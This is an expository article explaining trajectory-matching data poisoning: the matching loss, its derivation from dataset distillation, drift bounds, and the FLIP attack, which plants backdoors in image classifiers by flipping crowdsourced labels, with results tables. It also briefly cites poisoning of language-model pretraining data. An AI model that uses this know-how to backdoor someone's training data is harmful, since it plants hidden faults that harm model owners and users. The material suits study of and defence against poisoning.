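# Trajectory matching for data poisoning: training data chosen to make a victim's training run follow a target model

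## Data poisoning and the idea of copying a training run

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters some of the data without touching the model or the computer that trains it. Someone else then trains a model on that data without knowing this, and the finished model has a fault the attacker chose. Trajectory matching is a method for working out which alterations to make. The attacker first trains a model that has the fault, records how its parameters change during training, and then searches for ordinary-looking data that would make another model's parameters change in the same way.

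In the literature, "victim" refers to either the person who trains on the tampered data or the resulting model. The "expert model" is the attacker's own model, whose training run the victim is meant to imitate.

### Training as a path

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Put them in one long list $\theta$, and every possible setting of the network becomes a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Training usually starts at a random point. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples $B_t$, measures with a loss function $\ell$ how wrong the network's answers are, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

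$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \, \ell(\theta_t; B_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of each step. Over many thousands of steps, the parameters trace a path $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$, called the training trajectory. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point on this path.

The data enter this formula only through the batch, but they do so at every step. Each step also starts where the last one ended, so an example that shifts the parameters at step 10 changes the gradient that every other example produces at step 11. An attacker who controls some of the examples therefore has some influence over the whole training run. The victim still controls the architecture, the learning rate, the order of the batches and the initial parameters.

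### What poisoners want

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies poisoning by the attacker's objective. An availability attack makes the model useless by lowering its overall accuracy. The owner will usually notice because routine performance figures drop. A targeted attack changes the model's answers on one or a few inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily by adding a few examples with the wrong label, which the model then learns. Most research on targeted attacks therefore deals with clean-label poisons, which are altered examples whose labels still look correct to a person.

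A backdoor attack hides a behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that began this line of work, the attackers pasted a small patch onto some training images and relabelled them as a class they had picked. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class.

Evaluating a backdoor requires two measurements. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the victim model classifies correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the attacker's chosen class. In an example from *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023), the trigger is a set of small patches in the four corners of the picture. A successful attack makes the model classify a truck with those patches as a deer while it still recognises unmarked trucks. Corrupting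 more examples typically raises the attack success rate and lowers clean accuracy, so Jha and colleagues compare attacks by the whole trade-off curve and count a need for more corrupted examples against an attack.

The real-world poisonings that NIST lists were much cruder than attacks that require an optimiser. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to confuse Gmail's filter, and someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to the VirusTotal scanning service until it misclassified that family. All three systems kept updating on whatever data they received.

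*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data compromised language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest model saw more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. This weakens the argument that models trained once on a huge collection are safer because any one contributor supplies a tiny fraction of it. If the absolute number of poisons matters more than their share of the data, a small and carefully chosen set is worth an attacker's effort.

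### The attacker's ideal and what it costs

Suppose the attacker wants a backdoor. Write $D'$ for the training set after tampering and $\theta(D')$ for the model that the victim gets from it. Jha and colleagues state the ideal attack for the case where only labels may change. In general form it reads:

$$\max_{D'} \;\; \text{attack success}\big(\theta(D')\big) + \lambda \cdot \text{clean accuracy}\big(\theta(D')\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(D') = \arg\min_\theta \, L(\theta; D')$$

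This is a two-level (bilevel) optimisation. At the inner level, the victim finds parameters that fit whatever data it is given. At the outer level, the attacker chooses that data, knowing the victim will train on it. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much attack success the attacker will give up to keep the model looking normal. For a targeted or availability attack, only the outer objective changes.

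The obvious way to solve the problem is by gradient descent on the data: work out how a small change to one pixel would alter the finished model's behaviour, change the pixel accordingly, and repeat. The difficulty is that the finished model is the end of a long path. Let $x$ be the pixel and differentiate the update rule:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dx} = \left(I - \eta H_t\right)\frac{d\theta_t}{dx} \; - \; \eta \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x} \nabla_\theta \, \ell(\theta_t; B_t)$$

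Here $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at step $t$. The last term is the pixel's direct effect on the current step, and the term before it carries forward the effects of all earlier steps. To get the derivative at step $T$, the attacker must chain together $T$ of these relations, which means differentiating through the entire training run. In practice a program does this backwards from the end, so it needs every intermediate state of the run. The repeated multiplication can also make the result explode or vanish. In the 2010s, researchers used this method to poison simple learners but failed with deep networks.

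Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, say the naive version needs terabytes of storage even for MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits. Their algorithm saves a few states and re-runs stretches of training to recover the others. It computes the exact derivative and works for models with billions of parameters. On standard training recipes, however, the exact derivative was often infinite and generally unhelpful, so they also had to smooth the recipe, for instance by moving normalisation layers and changing the type of pooling layer.

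With both changes in place they ran an availability attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Rewriting 1,000 of the 40,000 training images cut test accuracy from 92% to 78%, where the best earlier attack under the same limits took off less than one point. The same poisons in an ordinary, unsmoothed recipe still brought accuracy down from 92.8% to 82.6%. (The attack could turn those 1,000 images into anything with valid pixel values, so nobody had to mistake them for photographs.)

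Jha and colleagues called the two-level problem computationally intractable in 2023. That is no longer quite true, but solving it still takes a lot of compute, because every update to the poisons takes more than a full training run and the attacker needs many updates.

The attacker must also know which training run to differentiate through. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the victim's architecture, parameters and training data, from black-box attackers, who can only query the model, and places grey-box attackers, who have partial knowledge, in between. Someone who poisons a dataset before release cannot have full white-box knowledge, because the victim's parameters do not exist yet, but they can know or guess the training recipe. Attackers usually build the poisons against a stand-in model and hope that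 they still work on the real one. Transfer is the extent to which poisons built for one architecture, dataset or training recipe work on another.

### A shortcut from dataset distillation

The method that needs less computation came from research on dataset distillation, the search for a tiny synthetic training set, perhaps a few images per class, that trains a model nearly as well as the full dataset does. *Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) treated the trained weights as a function of the synthetic images and improved the images by gradient descent, much as a poisoner would. The paper noted the resemblance and tested a malicious version, in which a few synthetic images were meant to make an already trained network mistake one category for another after a single gradient step. In tests on 200 networks whose exact weights the method had no access to, the attack clearly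 beat mislabelled real images on CIFAR-10, but some of those baselines did about as well on MNIST. The attack covered only one step on a trained network, which is far less than steering a whole training run.

In *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022) handled long training runs without differentiating through them. They first trained 200 "expert" networks on the real CIFAR-10 images, which took about eight GPU hours in total, and saved a checkpoint after every pass through the data. In each round of distillation, they picked a random expert and one of its earlier checkpoints, started a student network from those parameters, and trained it for a few steps on the synthetic images. They then adjusted the synthetic pixels to reduce the matching loss, a normalised squared distance between the student's parameters and those the expert had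 reached after many more steps on real data.

The checkpoints reduce computation because every round starts partway along a path that is already on disk, so the derivative has to pass through only the student's few steps. Earlier methods matched one step at a time, which takes even less computation, but small errors accumulate when a model later trains on the data for many steps. In tests on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes, Cazenavette and colleagues found that matching very short stretches generally gave worse distilled data than matching long ones.

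A small convolutional network (ConvNet) trained on ten synthetic images, one per class, reached 46.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With fifty images per class it reached about 71.5%, compared with 84.8% with the full training set of 50,000 images.

Those figures are for networks with the same architecture as the experts. With ten images per class, the ConvNet reached 64.3%, but a VGG network trained on the same images got 50.3%, a ResNet 46.4% and an AlexNet 34.2%. Cazenavette and colleagues took this as a sign of robustness, since their images still beat those from competing methods on two of the three unfamiliar architectures and roughly tied on the third. But accuracy fell by 14 to 30 points on those three networks, compared with 9 to 16 points for images from an earlier one-step method, which started lower, at 52.1%.

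Newer tests on larger images found worse transfer to unfamiliar architectures. *DIVER* (Xia, Shu and colleagues, 2026) tested trajectory-matched images of cat classes from ImageNet, with ten images for each of ten classes. The ConvNet for which the images were made scored 37.1%, while unfamiliar architectures averaged 16.1%, where guessing would score 10%. On a fruit subset, unfamiliar networks scored 18.9% with the distilled images and 19.6% with the same number of randomly chosen real photographs, a difference within the noise. Xia and colleagues then passed the cat images through a pretrained image generator to restore recognisable content. The average on unfamiliar architectures rose to 26.7% and the ConvNet's score fell to 28.3%, so a good part of what had made the images effective was specific to the ConvNet.

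Model size is a further obstacle. In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025) still rank trajectory matching and its variants as the best choice for extremely small synthetic sets, but write that it fails to scale to large models because of memory limits and unstable optimisation. For large pretrained networks, they match only the gradients of a linear classifier on top, with extra measures against overfitting, and get much better transfer. On a hundred-class version of ImageNet, one image per class made with the vision model DINO-v2 trained a classifier on another model, CLIP, to 77.0% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for images made with CLIP. Transfer still depended on the pair of models, as CLIP's images gave only 61.6% on a third model, MoCo-v3, whose own images gave 83.4%.

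This doesn't settle how well poisons transfer between networks, because distilled images have to supply everything a network learns, whereas poisons are usually mixed into a large body of real data and only have to alter the result. Still, an attacker has reason to worry about a victim who picks a different network.

### A corrupted expert

An attacker can adapt distillation by replacing the expert with a model that has a backdoor. They can train this model however they like, because they do so on their own machine, where nobody will inspect the data. Its checkpoints become the path for the victim's training to imitate. In the two-level problem, the attacker had to work out which data would lead to a certain behaviour at the end of training. Now they only have to check whether given data would move the parameters from one recorded point toward another. FLIP, an attack by Jha and colleagues,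 uses this approach to plant a backdoor by changing only labels.

Poisoned data also have to look normal, unlike distilled data. Distilled images often look like abstract smears of colour, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* that anyone can look through a set of a hundred images by hand. A poisoner who wants to go unnoticed in a larger dataset is limited to subtler changes, such as a few wrong labels among thousands of right ones, or edits too faint to see in a photograph. These limits make it harder to reproduce the expert's steps, so the match will be rougher.

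The attacker also has less control than someone distilling a dataset. The algorithm of Cazenavette and colleagues produces a learning rate along with the images, tuned so that the student's few steps cover the right distance, and the user of a distilled set can adopt it. A poisoning victim chooses their own learning rate and starts from their own random parameters, which are almost certainly not on the expert's recorded path.

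## The matching objective, step by step

In one round of trajectory matching, the student, which stands in for the victim, starts from an expert checkpoint $\theta_k$ and reaches $\varphi_{k+n}$ after $n$ steps on the attacker's data. The expert, $m$ steps after the same checkpoint, was at $\theta_{k+m}$. In symbols, the matching loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \frac{\|\varphi_{k+n} - \theta_{k+m}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+m} - \theta_k\|^2}$$

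The attacker adjusts the pixels or labels under their control to lower this number, then begins the next round from another checkpoint. Cazenavette and colleagues ran 10,000 such rounds for each distilled dataset and saw most of the improvement in the first 1,000. On CIFAR-10, the 10,000 rounds took 80 to 135 minutes. The formula has hardly changed since then, and *High-Order Progressive Trajectory Matching for Medical Image Dataset Distillation* (2025) uses the same form.

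### Reading the number

A loss of 0 means the student landed exactly on the expert's later checkpoint. A student that never moved would score 1, and a loss above 1 means the student ended further from that checkpoint than it began.

The denominator is the squared distance that the expert covered. A network's parameters move a long way early in training and very little later. Suppose the expert moves a distance of 1 in an early stretch and 0.01 in a late one, and the student misses by a tenth of the distance both times. The squared misses are 0.01 and 0.000001, so without the denominator the late stretch would have almost no influence on the data. With it, both stretches give a loss of 0.01. Cazenavette and colleagues add that the division helps even out differences in scale between layers. They also tried comparing the two networks' outputs instead of their parameters, without a clear gain.

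A low loss does not guarantee the behaviour the attacker wants, because the distance weights every parameter equally. For example, a model might have two parameters, with the backdoor carried by the second. If the expert moves by (1, 0.1) and the student by (1, 0), the loss is about 0.01, but the student has no backdoor. The attacker relies on the backdoor making up enough of the expert's movement for a good match to include it.

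### Which checkpoint, and how many steps

Very late checkpoints are poor starting points because the expert's parameter changes there are small and uninformative. Cazenavette and colleagues therefore set a latest permitted starting epoch (an epoch is one pass through the data). If this limit is too early, the synthetic images are never optimized for training a partly trained network. The best limit on CIFAR-10 was epoch 2 with one synthetic image per class, epoch 20 with ten and epoch 40 with fifty. *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* (2023) similarly reports that as the synthetic set grows, matching the late part of the path starts to help and matching the early part tends to hurt.

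In distillation, $n$ is much smaller than $m$ because a few steps on a tiny dataset have to replace many steps on a large one. For CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, Cazenavette and colleagues matched 30 student steps to two epochs of expert training. A larger $n$ required a larger $m$, and the tuned learning rate fell as $n$ rose.

A poisoner has less reason to compress, since the victim will train on a dataset of ordinary size. FLIP, the label-flipping attack by Jha and colleagues, sets $n = m = 1$. *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025) uses $n = m = 8$. One attack in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong) matches a single poisoned step to several expert steps. At equal learning rates, the one poisoned gradient then has to equal the sum of $m$ expert gradients, which is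 hard to achieve with small edits to a few images.

### The memory bill

Differentiating through the student's $n$ steps takes far less computation than differentiating through a whole training run, but a program normally still stores the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows in proportion to $n$. *Scaling Up Dataset Distillation to ImageNet-1K with Constant Memory* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 47 GB for 30 steps on CIFAR-10 with fifty images per class. The largest experiment by Cazenavette and colleagues used 144 GB across six graphics cards.

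Cui and colleagues offer a way to hold only one step in memory at a time. Write $X_i$ for the batch at student step $i$ and $H_j$ for the matrix of second derivatives at step $j$. The full derivative of the end point is

$$\frac{\partial \varphi_{k+n}}{\partial X_i} = -\eta\,(I - \eta H_{n-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_{i+1})\; \frac{\partial}{\partial X_i}\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\varphi_{k+i}; X_i)$$

The factors in brackets describe how a change at step $i$ alters the gradients at all later steps. Cui and colleagues call their calculation exact, but their formula has only the last term and omits the brackets. When the steps are short and the loss surface is smooth, each bracket is close to the identity matrix, so omitting them changes the result little. In their tests, the resulting images performed as well as those from the original method. With 50 steps on CIFAR-100, memory use fell about fivefold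 and running time rose by 27%.

Even with only eight steps, Lee and colleagues multiply the loss by 100 to keep very small derivatives from being rounded to zero. This does not otherwise affect their result, because they use only the sign of the derivative and change each pixel by a fixed amount.

### One step each

With $n = m = 1$ the loss takes a simpler form. Let $g_{\text{expert}}$ be the gradient that the expert's batch produces at $\theta_k$, and $g_{\text{poison}}$ the gradient of the attacker's batch at the same point. With plain gradient descent,

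$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, g_{\text{expert}}, \qquad \varphi_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, g_{\text{poison}}$$

Subtracting the two removes $\theta_k$ and leaves $\eta^2$ above and below the line, where it cancels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \frac{\|g_{\text{poison}} - g_{\text{expert}}\|^2}{\|g_{\text{expert}}\|^2}$$

So one-step trajectory matching is a form of gradient matching. Clean examples that appear unaltered in both batches contribute the same gradient to each, so they cancel in the numerator. Weight decay, which pulls all parameters slightly toward zero at each step, also cancels there, as does ordinary momentum carried over from the same earlier steps, though both still affect the denominator. The simplification fails for an optimiser like Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. It also fails over multiple steps, because from the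 second step on the two gradients are computed at different parameter values, and the learning rate determines how far apart those values are.

Other gradient-matching methods use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Write $r$ for the length of the poison gradient divided by the length of the expert gradient, and $c$ for the cosine. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = r^2 - 2rc + 1$$

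A cosine objective minimizes $1 - c$ and does not constrain $r$, so a poison gradient that points in the right direction has zero loss even if it is a hundred times too short. The matching loss depends on both $c$ and $r$, and for a given positive $c$ it is lowest at $r = c$, where it equals $1 - c^2$. An attacker who cannot get the direction right can therefore still reduce the loss by shortening the poison gradient.

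The evidence is mixed on whether cosine or squared distance works better. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, chose the cosine for their poisoning attack because gradient lengths vary so much during training that faint edits to a few images could not match them throughout. They also found that squared distance made a stronger attack on small, thin networks. Cazenavette and colleagues tried a cosine distance between parameters for distillation and got worse results than with squared distance. *Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2022) proposes adding a term for the distance between the gradients, because the gradient of a small synthetic set shrinks to almost nothing within a few steps and the angle of a near-zero gradient carries little information. A distilled set has to supply all of the student's movement, so length plausibly matters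 more there than for a handful of poisons among real data.

### A worked example

This example uses a linear model with two parameters, starting at $\theta = (0, 0)$ and trained with a step size of 0.1. The loss for an input $x$ with label $y$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - \theta \cdot x)^2$, summed over the batch. The first coordinate of each input represents the ordinary content of an image, and the second represents the strength of the trigger. Labels are −1 for the true class and +1 for the attacker's class.

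At the starting point the model outputs 0 for every input, so each example's gradient is $-y\,x$. The expert's batch has two examples. A clean image (1, 0) labelled −1 gives the gradient (1, 0), and a triggered image (1, 1) labelled +1 gives (−1, −1). The two gradients add up to (0, −1), so the expert moves to (0, 0.1). It now outputs 0.1 for the triggered image, which leans toward the attacker's class, and still outputs 0 for the clean one.

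The attacker cannot put a triggered image into the victim's data. The student trains on two clean images, $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (1, 0.5)$, and the attacker can only change their labels. Image $b$ happens to contain something that looks like half a trigger. If both images keep their true labels, the student's gradient is (1, 0) + (1, 0.5) = (2, 0.5). This differs from the expert's (0, −1) by (2, 1.5), so the loss is 4 + 2.25 = 6.25. The table repeats this calculation for every choice of labels.

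| Labels of $a$ and $b$ | Student moves to | Matching loss | 1 − cosine | Output on triggered (1, 1) | Output on clean (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 (true) | (−0.2, −0.05) | 6.25 | 1.24 | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| +1, −1 (flip $a$) | (0, −0.05) | 2.25 | 2 | −0.05 | 0 |
| −1, +1 (flip $b$) | (0, 0.05) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| +1, +1 (flip both) | (0.2, 0.05) | 4.25 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

Flipping $b$ is the best choice. The ordinary content of the two images then pushes the first parameter in opposite directions and cancels out, so the student learns only to associate the half-trigger with the attacker's class. The student moves in exactly the expert's direction, but half as far. Fractional labels between −1 and +1 would not improve the match, because a perfect match would need the labels −2 and +2.

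Flipping both labels gives the strongest response to the triggered image, but the student also assigns the clean image to the attacker's class. The loss is therefore high, because the expert's path leads to a model that has the backdoor but still classifies clean images correctly.

The second row shows that squared distance can be misleading. Flipping $a$ cuts the loss from 6.25 to 2.25, but the student moves in the opposite direction to the expert. The loss falls only because the student moves less. By the cosine measure, this is the worst of the four choices.

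The useful labels to flip are therefore those of images that already resemble the trigger. In a linear model, this resemblance is easy to see because each example's gradient is a multiple of its input. In a deep network, the gradients have to be similar, and two images with similar pixels may not have similar gradients.

### How errors build up

Each round of matching resets the student to a point on the expert's path, but a victim trains from beginning to end without that correction. Jha and colleagues point out that the victim would reproduce the expert exactly if the loss were zero at every step. In practice they expect some drift, which should grow smoothly with the loss if training is not too chaotic.

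The drift has a simple structure, which Du, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing the Accumulated Trajectory Error to Improve Dataset Distillation*, set out for stretches of training. For single steps it goes as follows. Let the victim start where the expert started and take plain gradient steps on the poisoned data. The gap between them after the next step is

$$\varphi_{t+1} - \theta_{t+1} = (\varphi_t - \theta_t) - \eta\,\big[g_{\text{poison}}(\varphi_t) - g_{\text{poison}}(\theta_t)\big] - \eta\,\big[g_{\text{poison}}(\theta_t) - g_{\text{expert}}(\theta_t)\big]$$

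The first term is the gap the victim already had. The middle bracket is the extra error from computing the gradient at the victim's parameters instead of the expert's, which the matching loss does not measure. The last bracket is the mismatch on the expert's path, which the attacker has been reducing.

Now suppose that the mismatch never exceeds $\varepsilon$, and that the poisoned gradient is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the parameters by a distance $d$ changes it by at most $Ld$. Write $d_t$ for the size of the gap. Then

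$$d_{t+1} \le (1 + \eta L)\, d_t + \eta\varepsilon$$

The gap starts at zero, and applying the rule $T$ times gives a geometric series:

$$d_T \le \eta\varepsilon \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} (1 + \eta L)^i = \eta\varepsilon\, \frac{(1 + \eta L)^T - 1}{\eta L}$$

If $L$ were zero, the errors would add up to $T\eta\varepsilon$ without compounding. With $\eta L = 0.01$, the factor multiplying $\eta\varepsilon$ is about 170 after 100 steps and about 2.1 million after 1,000.

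For example, suppose that every expert gradient has the same length and the mismatch is a tenth of that length, which corresponds to a matching loss of 0.01. After 100 steps, the victim's distance from the expert is at most 17% of the length of the expert's path. After 1,000 steps, the bound is about 210 times the length of the path, which rules out almost nothing. Halving the mismatch halves the bound, but under these assumptions another 70 steps double it again.

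The bound is so loose because it assumes that every error points in the worst direction and that the loss surface amplifies the existing gap as much as possible at each step. The loss surfaces of neural networks have some regions that widen the gap, but they often shrink it instead. If the path lay in a bowl that curved upward in every direction with curvature at least $\mu$, and the step size were at most $1/L$, each step would shrink the existing gap, and the total would never exceed $\varepsilon/\mu$ however long the victim trained. The bound is therefore no evidence that long runs escape the attacker's control. But because it is so loose, a low matching loss cannot prove that an attack will work, and the attacker has to train test victims and measure the results.

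Experiments with distilled data show drift from the expert's path. Du and colleagues trained networks on synthetic images, some for two epochs from various points on an expert's path and others for 50 epochs from the beginning. The long runs' test loss exceeded the expert's by much more than the short runs' did. Cazenavette and colleagues measured how close training on synthetic images could get to parameters many real-data steps ahead. Training on images from a one-step method failed at long range, while training on images matched over longer stretches got much closer.

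One remedy is to add random noise to the student's starting point, so that the data still work when the victim is slightly off the path. Du and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 72.7% with fifty images per class but fell from 65.4% to 63.2% with ten, perhaps because so few images could not serve a wider range of starting points. They got better results by training the expert to stay in flat regions, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. This reduced the curvature that $L$ stands for in the bound, and accuracy with fifty images per class rose to 73.8%. The gain was larger on an unfamiliar network, AlexNet, where accuracy rose from 48.2% to 53.8%. A poisoner could train a corrupted expert in the same way.

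### What the objective presupposes

The matching loss describes a student that the attacker controls completely. To carry over to a victim, it needs several things to hold at least roughly:

- The victim starts where the expert did. In fact victims start from random parameters of their own, and closeness between separate runs is a slippery notion. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves a network's outputs unchanged but moves its parameters somewhere else. Attackers usually match many experts with different random starts and hope to find data that push any network toward the same behaviour. In distillation on CIFAR-100, Cazenavette and colleagues got most of the benefit from the first 20 experts and almost none beyond 200.
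- The victim uses the expert's architecture. Without the same parameters in the same arrangement, the subtraction in the formula has no meaning. Poisons may still work on another network, but the objective gives no reason to expect it.
- The victim trains on the data the attacker had in mind. This includes the examples that the attacker leaves alone, since they also move the parameters, and any processing of the images. Victims commonly crop and flip images at random during training. An attacker who alters pixels can simulate this only with operations that they can differentiate through.
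- The victim uses a similar optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and trains for a similar time. The learning rate cancels only for a single plain step, and even then a victim with a different rate soon reaches points where nobody has checked the match. Dao and colleagues found that plain matching gave weaker attacks than they wanted, and put this down to training randomness and to differences in such settings between the attacker's model and the victim's.

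## FLIP: a backdoor planted by changing labels only

FLIP (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison) plants a backdoor by changing only the training labels, whereas a conventional backdoor attack puts the trigger into the training images. A dataset owner who took every photograph themselves could therefore still be vulnerable. Jha and colleagues built FLIP on the one-step form of trajectory matching. With 1,000 wrong labels among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set, they produced classifiers that labeled almost every truck image containing the trigger as a deer.

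### Who controls the labels

Strangers label many image datasets for small fees. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for such tasks, labelled the more than 14 million images in ImageNet. Anyone can join, and honest workers make many mistakes, so Jha and colleagues argue that a colluding group could add malicious labels unnoticed. In their scenario, the attacker receives clean images and returns labels, most of them correct.

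FLIP changes 2% or 3% of the labels. The number of wrong labels would not reveal the attack, because human labelling can produce more errors than that. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each CIFAR-10 training image. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and combining the three still left 9.03% wrong.

Collecting several labels per image makes the attack harder, though. Suppose the owner assigns images to workers at random and takes the majority of three votes, and honest workers are always right. An attacker who runs a tenth of the accounts then controls at least two votes on just under 3% of the images and cannot choose which ones, whereas FLIP needs particular images. Some owners also use statistical methods that estimate each worker's reliability. *Blackbox Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* explains that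 these methods give little weight to workers who disagree with the majority, although attackers have found ways to disguise themselves from at least one of them. The threat is more plausible when one party supplies all the labels, as a labelling contractor might.

### From experts to flipped labels

The attacker first chooses a trigger, a source class (truck) and a target class (deer). To train an expert, they take the CIFAR-10 training set, add a triggered copy of each of its 5,000 trucks with the label "deer", and train a network on the combined set for 20 epochs. Jha and colleagues trained 50 experts, each with its own random starting point and batch order, and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, or about four times an epoch.

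They then search for labels that would make clean images produce the same training steps. Every clean image gets ten adjustable numbers, called logits, one for each class. A standard function, the softmax, turns these into a soft label, meaning a label given as probabilities over all classes. The soft labels start close to the true ones, and each round of the search goes as follows:

1. Pick a random expert and one of its checkpoints.
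2. From that checkpoint, take one training step on a batch of the expert's poisoned data.
3. Go back to the checkpoint and take one step on the same batch, but with the clean version of each triggered image and with the current soft labels.
4. Adjust the logits to reduce the matching loss between the two end points.

The search goes through the whole dataset 25 times.

Labels are easier to optimise in this way than pixels. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an image $x$ with soft label $y$ contributes the gradient

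$$-\sum_c y_c \, \nabla_\theta \log p_c(x; \theta)$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. This is linear in the label. For plain gradient steps on a batch of $b$ images, the matching loss therefore has a simple derivative:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}}{\partial y_c} = \frac{2}{b\,\|g_{\text{expert}}\|^2}\,\big(g_{\text{expert}} - g_{\text{poison}}\big)\cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_c(x;\theta)$$

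The bracket is the part of the expert's gradient that the current labels do not reproduce. Labelling the image as class $c$ would contribute the gradient $-\nabla_\theta \log p_c$. If this gradient points the same way as the missing part, the derivative is negative, and the search moves the label toward $c$. The calculation needs only first derivatives of the network, whereas an attacker who edits pixels must also compute how each pixel changes the gradient.

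An annotator has to submit a class, not a list of probabilities, so the last stage is rounding. Each image gets a score, which is its largest wrong-class logit minus its true-class logit. With $z_c$ for the logit of class $c$ and $t$ for the true class, the score is

$$s = \max_{c \neq t} z_c - z_t$$

If a truck ends the search with a logit of 2 for "truck", 3.5 for "deer" and less for everything else, its score is 1.5. The attacker takes the $m$ images with the highest scores, changes each label to the highest-scoring wrong class, and leaves all other labels true. The choice of $m$ sets the trade-off between attack success and clean accuracy. Jha and colleagues also tried flipping images at random or those with the lowest scores, and both made the attack much weaker. Adding a penalty during the search to keep most soft labels at their true values made almost no difference. (A variant, softFLIP,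 skips the rounding for victims who accept probabilities as labels.)

Most of the flips are on trucks, and most assign the label "deer", although the rule specifies neither. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reports that, of 1,500 flips, 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 carried the label "deer". When Dey and Islam ran the method to turn dogs into cats, 1,416 flips were on dogs and 1,499 carried the label "cat".

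Jha and colleagues estimate that an attack takes just under one GPU-hour, with ten minutes to train a single expert and forty to generate a set of labels.

### Results when the attacker knows the set-up

In the main experiments, the victim uses the same architecture, training settings and images as the experts, but its own random starting point and batch order. Jha and colleagues trained victims for 200 epochs, ten times as long as the experts, and averaged each result over ten victims. They used three triggers:

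- The sinusoidal trigger adds faint stripes across the whole picture, changing pixel values by at most 6 on a scale of 255.
- The Turner trigger puts a black-and-white patch of 3 × 3 pixels in each of the four corners.
- The pixel trigger recolours three single pixels.

The table gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, both in per cent. With no labels flipped, the attack success rate was at most 0.3% in every row.

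| Dataset, network, trigger | No flips (clean accuracy) | 300 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32, sinusoidal | 92.38 | 54.9 / 92.09 | 87.2 / 91.73 | 99.4 / 90.68 | 99.8 / 89.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32, Turner | 92.52 | 95.3 / 92.03 | 99.6 / 91.59 | 99.5 / 90.80 | 99.9 / 89.91 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32, pixel | 92.57 | 6.0 / 91.67 | 10.8 / 91.24 | 21.2 / 90.00 | 29.9 / 88.92 |
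| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, sinusoidal | 94.09 | 32.2 / 93.94 | 49.0 / 93.55 | 81.2 / 92.73 | 82.4 / 92.17 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19, sinusoidal | 93.00 | 9.2 / 92.48 | 21.4 / 92.16 | 48.0 / 91.11 | 69.5 / 90.44 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32, sinusoidal | 78.96 | 24.7 / 78.69 | 45.4 / 78.52 | 82.2 / 77.61 | 95.2 / 76.64 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, sinusoidal | 82.67 | 29.9 / 82.48 | 35.8 / 81.91 | 81.9 / 81.25 | 95.3 / 80.28 |
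| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18, sinusoidal | 61.61 | 31.6 / 61.23 | 56.0 / 61.25 | 56.0 / 61.45 | 57.0 / 60.94 |

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32 and the sinusoidal trigger, flipping 1,000 labels lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points and made the attack succeed 99.4% of the time. With the Turner trigger, 300 flips were enough to raise the success rate above 95%.

The pixel trigger succeeded only 29.9% of the time after 1,500 flips, probably because flipped labels can only teach a victim to react to something that clean images already contain. In the linear example earlier, the useful image happened to contain half a trigger. Photographs often have faint striping or contrast in the corners, but very few have three specific colours at three specific points.

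The results for VGG-19 are harder to explain, and network size alone can't account for them. On CIFAR-10, the larger networks needed more flips, and VGG-19 is the largest of the three, with 144 million parameters against 11.4 million for ResNet-18 and 0.5 million for ResNet-32. But on CIFAR-100, the two ResNets were almost equally vulnerable at 1,000 flips and above, despite their difference in size.

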